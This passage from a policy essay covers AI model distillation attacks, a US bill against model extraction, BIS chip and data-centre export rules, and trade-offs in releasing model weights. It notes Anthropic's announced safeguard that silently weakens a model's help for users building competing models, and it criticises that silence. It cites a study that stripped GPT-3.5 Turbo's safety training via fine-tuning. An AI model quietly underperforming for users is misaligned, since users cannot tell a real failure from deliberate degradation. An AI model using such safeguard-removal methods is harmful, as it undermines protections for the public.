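The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, forbids access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not broken this law when he searched a database in exchange for a bribe, because his job entitled him to use it. A customer with a genuine account who trains a model on the answers could make a similar argument, but someone who uses stolen API keys could not. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, thinks neither this law nor trade-secret law is likely to be enough against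 large campaigns with state connections.

The government could also put the companies on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. But Zhipu was already on the list when, according to Anthropic, it distilled Claude. A listing mainly cuts a company off from chips and other technology. It is unclear whether it also restricts API access, because BIS has generally not treated the use of software over the internet as an export.

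Sanctions would be harsher, because the President could freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened both sanctions and Entity List designations in July. A month earlier, according to Reuters, the administration had held back from listing more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

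Sanctions on Alibaba or Moonshot could also hurt American businesses. Airbnb uses Alibaba models in its customer support, and Anysphere built its main model from one of Moonshot's, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Both companies could be left unsure whether they could keep using what they had built.

### The bill in Congress

U.S. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, on 15 April 2026. It would give the executive branch 180 days to identify foreign organisations responsible for "model extraction attacks" and those that supply them with fraudulent accounts. Officials would publish a list of these organisations and vote on whether to add each one to the Entity List. The President could also choose to impose sanctions. Just Security considers this discretion useful because he could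 offer to withhold sanctions if a company stopped.

As introduced, the bill defines an attack as unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to develop or improve another model. The extraction must also involve bypassing access controls, using fraudulent credentials or violating terms that specifically forbid such training. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume and timing of the requests, or from the use of coordinated accounts. Training that follows the developer's terms is exempt.

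The Center for Data Innovation objects that this definition relies too heavily on terms of service. A company could turn an ordinary practice into an "attack" by rewriting its terms. The bill also counts any foreigner who carries out an attack as an "entity of concern", wherever they live. A Finnish university that openly paid for a few thousand Claude answers and used them to train a small model without permission could qualify. Officials would be unlikely to sanction it, but they shouldn't have the option. Requiring fraud or stolen credentials would cover the conduct Anthropic describes without giving private companies so much power over what counts as an attack.

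The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. As of early December, neither chamber was known to have passed the bill. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a November push to add language from other bills, mainly on chips. If H.R. 8283 does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses.

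A milder bill from October would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. It would make sense to agree on a definition before punishing anyone for these attacks.

### Is distillation wrong?

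Almost every AI developer trains on machine-generated text. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate when a company uses its own models or has permission. Interconnects calls synthetic data arguably researchers' most useful tool for improving models day to day, and Olmo 3's developers used it heavily. Interconnects also says that academics worried in 2022 and 2023 about terms forbidding competitive use, but that no company acted against the smaller developers. The companies now object mainly when the competitor is large, secretive and Chinese.

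American laboratories also trained on other people's work without asking. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train Claude on books it had bought, but did not extend that ruling to its library of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Its conduct weakens any claim that learning from someone else's text is theft in itself, though it doesn't excuse a competitor's use of stolen credit cards. The judge's distinction between bought and pirated books is useful for distillation too. A developer that pays openly for a model's outputs and trains on them has done something much less serious than one that gets them by fraud, even if both have broken the same terms of service.

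Chinese developers also publish many of their own models and methods, and American companies build on them, as Anysphere did. This reduces the commercial harm of distillation to the United States as a whole, though not necessarily to Anthropic. It does not address the concern that dangerous abilities will spread without safeguards.

The controls can hamper legitimate research. Early work on machine reasoning used the reasoning traces that Gemini showed before Google hid them. Researchers who want to know whether a model's reasoning explains its behaviour need the full trace, because a summary may leave out the step that went wrong. They can study open-weight models instead, but their findings may not apply to the closed models that most people use.

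Anthropic went further in June with a separate safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop competing models. It said the safeguard would make the model less effective at some of this work without telling the user, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The software developer Willison (2026) believed it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind. An honest researcher who got a poor result would not know whether the model had failed or Anthropic had weakened it. A visible refusal would let them appeal or use another model.

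Developers could give vetted researchers full reasoning records under contract, much as they already give vetted security teams access to more of their models' cyber abilities. A few thousand records would be enough for many studies but of little use to a company trying to train a leading model. Developers would still choose who may examine their products, so an outside body should handle at least some applications, especially those from researchers who have criticised the developer.

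## How controlling a file differs from controlling a chip

American developers can slow distillation, but they cannot take back the answers a competitor has already collected. Governments have more control over chips, because a chip is a physical object that only a few factories can make. In November 2026 a single American rule removed model weights from the control list and tightened the controls on chips, including chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over the internet.

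### Copying, counting and getting things back

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can send it in about 13 minutes.

Chips are much harder to move than files. Nvidia sells its H100 in servers that hold eight chips and weigh about 130 kilograms. A shipment of 750 H100s would fill 94 servers weighing about 12 tonnes, and they would draw close to a megawatt when running.

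| Property | Weights of a large model | A single dangerous output | An advanced AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Tens of thousands of dollars |
| Suppliers | The developer, then anyone with a copy | Anyone who has seen it | A few designers and factories |
| Visibility at a border | None if sent online | None | Customs officers can open the crate |
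| Does the sender still have it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the sender get it back? | Not reliably | No | Sometimes, and it can refuse repairs |
| Loss of value | Fast, as better models appear | A software flaw loses value once users patch it, but a toxin design may never do so | Over several years |
| Can others recreate it? | Often within months, with enough chips and skill | Often, if the methods are public | Only with very advanced factories |

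A partial failure of controls matters much less for chips than for model weights. If smugglers get 5 per cent of the chips a country wants past customs, the country has 5 per cent of the computing power it wanted. But anyone who gets one copy of a model's weights has the whole model and can make as many copies as they like.

Officials can also ration chips. For certain sales to China, the Federal Register (2026) limits a company's total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves. Limiting the number of copies of a file would be pointless, because the first recipient can make more.

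Chip theft is easier to notice than the theft of model weights because the chips are missing from the rack. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may find out only from its security logs.

Model weights lose commercial value faster than chips, but they don't necessarily become less dangerous. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon in 2026, the same file can still do so in 2030 unless defences have improved.

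### The November 2026 rule on data centres

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers.

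The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Under section 744.24 of the EAR, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

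BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives TechCrunch's rounder figure of 750.

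Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting work between "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta, each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, their TPP is added together, and the total of 12.7 million exceeds it.

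The threshold is low compared with the January 2025 rule, which let exporters send each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Export Compliance Daily. But it still allows a good deal of computing. OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model with 2.1 million H100-hours, which 750 H100s could supply in about four months. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, the same chips would take about two years to complete a training run as large as the largest Chinese ones, estimated at 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

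BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its rules. The new rule attaches the licence requirement to the hardware instead. An operator that already has the chips needs a licence before it starts using them to provide the restricted amount of computing power. BIS calls this change of use a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chips stay in the same rack. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the requirement applies to anyone who possesses the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it, with no exception for data centres run by American companies.

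The restriction also requires a licence if a customer uses remote access to train or supply models for companies from the restricted countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If a Singaporean firm trained a large model for a Beijing client, the data centre it used could therefore need a licence. BIS no longer lists weights, but it can still restrict some of the computing power used to produce them.

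Systems that only rank or recommend commercial products, services or content are exempt. Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence. BIS will review applications case by case (National Law Review, 2026).

BIS also claims that some of this business was illegal before November. It reads a 2023 rule as already requiring suppliers to have a licence if a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power. WilmerHale doubts that BIS clearly has the legal authority for every part of the new rule, because Congress has not passed the remote-access bill that BIS supported.

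### Watching the hardware

The Megaspeed case shows how officials can investigate hardware and how long that can take. According to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), the Singapore company bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. It denies diverting any to China. American officials opened an investigation in 2024. They later visited Megaspeed's sites with Singaporean police, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The case was still open in November 2026.

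Inspectors can count the chips in a building and compare the total with sales records. Officials have also reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would make a large undeclared site harder to hide.

But inspecting a chip doesn't show who is using it, so officials depend on the data centre's customer records, and a Chinese company could rent through a firm that hides its ownership. BIS therefore expects suppliers to check how data centres vet their customers, and a refusal to provide the information counts against the sale. When the government tries to control remote use, it has the same trouble identifying users that Anthropic had in June.

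### How far open models trail closed ones

A developer that withholds its weights gains little if an equally good open model appears the next day. The lag between closed and open models is therefore a rough guide to how long withholding weights can delay access to similar capabilities.

In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models had taken 5 to 22 months to match the scores of the best closed models, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, it used an index that combines many benchmarks and put the average delay at about three months. Britain's AI Security Institute gave a range of four to eight months in December 2025.

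In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and the gap was smaller in most other subjects. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad, but other testers have found gaps too.

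These results differ partly because the organisations measured different things. An average can hide a large gap in one skill, and developers can train models to do well on public benchmarks without making them as good at unfamiliar work. The gap in hacking has stayed wide, as Kimi K3's results on the simulated company network showed.

The estimates in months all date from 2024 and 2025, so they may not describe current models well. They also measure the gap while the leading developers keep their weights secret, and that gap would disappear the day one of them published its best model. Withholding weights probably delays the spread of general abilities by several months, and perhaps longer for the hardest cyber tasks.

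### Who has to wait

Those months of delay help only if the people delayed are the ones who would misuse the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare four policies: keeping a model on the developer's servers, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with minimal restrictions.

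Commey divides people into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can steal weights, distil a model or use a foreign substitute. Defenders are the many people who maintain and protect software, often with little money. Opportunists would misuse a model if it were easy to get, but would not go to much trouble to get it.

Commey assumes that when a developer withholds a model, adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. The chance of getting one in the next month stays constant for those still waiting, so a rate of λ per year gives an average wait of 1/λ years. The baseline rates, which are assumed rather than measured, are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. They give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

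Commey's main result is that withholding gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. Commey discounts future years at a rate ρ, so earlier access counts for more. A group that finds substitutes at rate λ has a discounted access time of λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)). At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that comes to 19 years for adversaries and about 18.7 for defenders, a difference of about four months.

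At the baseline rates, immediate publication would help defenders more than adversaries, provided both groups found the model equally useful. If the model were withheld for a year, 61 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders would be expected to have a substitute by the end of that year. Publishing at the start would give all of them access, adding 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. If defenders got less than about 78 per cent as much use out of the model as adversaries did, publication would help adversaries more.

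Opportunists can reverse the conclusion. They have almost no substitutes, so publication gives them nearly the full benefit. For example, if a unit of capability does as much good with defenders as it does harm with adversaries, and a fifth as much harm with opportunists, publication adds 0.50 units of protection and 0.39 + 0.20 = 0.59 units of harm, so withholding is better.

In a fuller version of Commey's analysis with 13 uncertain inputs, each of the four policies was best for some combination of values, and the results depended strongly on the ranges Commey chose. Commey does not claim that publishing is usually right. The work is useful for identifying what a developer would need to measure before claiming that delay helps defenders.

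Commey also calculates when a head start works for defenders, who have to deploy their fixes before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If deployment takes six months on average and the release comes after six months, a given defender has about a 52 per cent chance of finishing in time, assuming adversaries find substitutes at the baseline rate. Cutting the average deployment time to three months raises the chance to 74 per cent. Helping maintainers repair software faster can therefore make a short head start much more valuable.

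The weakest assumption is that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. When a Chinese developer publishes a strong model, both can download it that day. Adversaries then gain a lead only through theft, distillation and other routes closed to ordinary defenders. Programmes for vetted security teams also shorten defenders' wait, which makes withholding look better than it does at the baseline rates.

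### A decision that goes only one way

A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing it, but it can publish a withheld model later. Developers that are unsure whether to publish therefore have a reason to wait, as long as they expect to learn something in the meantime.

Publishing a hypothetical model would bring 10 units of benefit a year for five years, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the model has a hidden ability that would cause 100 units of harm. Publishing now has an expected value of 50 − 20 = 30. If a year of testing would be certain to reveal any such ability, the developer could wait, lose one year's benefits and publish only if the model was safe. Waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 40 = 32, slightly more than publishing now.

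But if the tests missed the danger half the time, the developer would still publish a dangerous model in 10 per cent of cases. Waiting would then be worth 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 100 = 26, less than the value of publishing at once. Waiting is also worth less if a competitor is likely to publish a similar model during the year.

Withholding can also cause permanent losses. A hospital that lacks a good defensive tool might lose patient records to an attacker, which a later release would not undo. Commey's baseline assigns an irreversible cost only to publishing, but other runs include losses from withholding, such as a breach at the provider or political control over who gets access. Irreversibility is a good reason to test a much more capable model carefully before publishing it, but a poor reason to hold back one that adds little to what people can already download.

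### Would hardware controls work better?

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models can move risk to places where nobody monitors it. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, points out that only 30 countries host public cloud centres with the chips used for AI. Elsewhere, an open-weight model is often the only practical way to run AI without depending on a foreign provider. If governments took that option away, people might turn to unofficial copies or to suppliers not subject to Western rules.

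Gomes also argues that keeping weights closed does not stop people from training away a model's safeguards. In a 2024 study, researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. This is a good argument for supervising fine-tuning services, but it doesn't make open and closed models equivalent. OpenAI can inspect the training examples or shut the service down, but it can't do either for a model on someone else's computer.

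Gomes would let people share weights widely and would build the controls into the chips instead. A chip could produce a verifiable record of what it was running (attestation) and limit large jobs that lacked such a record. An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency could oversee the system. On this view, weights are like encryption programs, which spread despite export controls, so officials should focus on something they can count, as nuclear inspectors count centrifuges.

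Model weights, like encryption software, are easy to copy, but delaying their spread can be more valuable. Encryption methods stay useful for decades, so a government gains little by delaying their spread six months. Delaying the spread of a leading hacking model by six months may give software makers enough time to repair many of the flaws it could find.

It also leaves out the hardware that large models need. Encryption software runs on any laptop, but Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion weights. At one byte each, holding them in memory takes at least 25 H100s, which cost about $750,000 at $30,000 a chip. Most criminals who download the file cannot run it on their own hardware. They can rent chips, but the rental company can then watch for abuse.

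This barrier is getting lower. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve the number of chips, usually with some loss of quality. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Smaller models already run on ordinary computers. A model that needs 25 expensive chips today may therefore have a much cheaper equivalent within a few years.

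Smuggling is a problem for Gomes's own proposal. As evidence that restrictions drive activity underground, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, seven times the threshold in the November rule. The buyers would also have a reason to disable or avoid any monitoring built into the chips. But smugglers must repeat the work for every shipment, so chip controls can still limit a rival's total supply.

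Hardware controls would also take longer to put in place. Gomes acknowledges that older hardware and large-scale attestation are unsolved problems. Data centres will keep using their existing chips for years, and a government cannot easily add tamper-resistant monitoring to those chips. A developer, by contrast, can decide today not to publish a model. Governments should develop hardware controls alongside careful release decisions, because published weights will still be in circulation if those controls fail.

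### A file, a fact and a stream of answers

How well a control on information works depends a good deal on how much information someone needs to take. Limiting transfers to one megabyte a second would make the theft of a terabyte of weights take more than 11 days. The same limit would not stop someone from taking the genetic code for a small protein toxin, which is about a kilobyte and would transfer in a thousandth of a second. A person could also copy the code onto a sheet of paper by hand.

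Developers can protect large weight files with guarded storage, slow network connections and a careful decision before the first release. Those measures do little for a single dangerous fact once several people know it. A better approach is to tell very few people, set a date to review whether the fact should stay secret, and make it less dangerous in the meantime, for example by patching a software flaw or screening DNA orders for a toxin's sequence.

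A stream of outputs needs a different approach because each answer may be harmless. At about four bytes per token, the text of Alibaba's alleged exchanges with Claude would total 6 to 15 terabytes, several times the size of a trillion-weight model. Checking each answer for dangerous content would miss most of these exchanges. But a provider that watches for patterns across accounts can cut off access during the collection, preventing much of the loss even if it doesn't identify the competitor on the first day.
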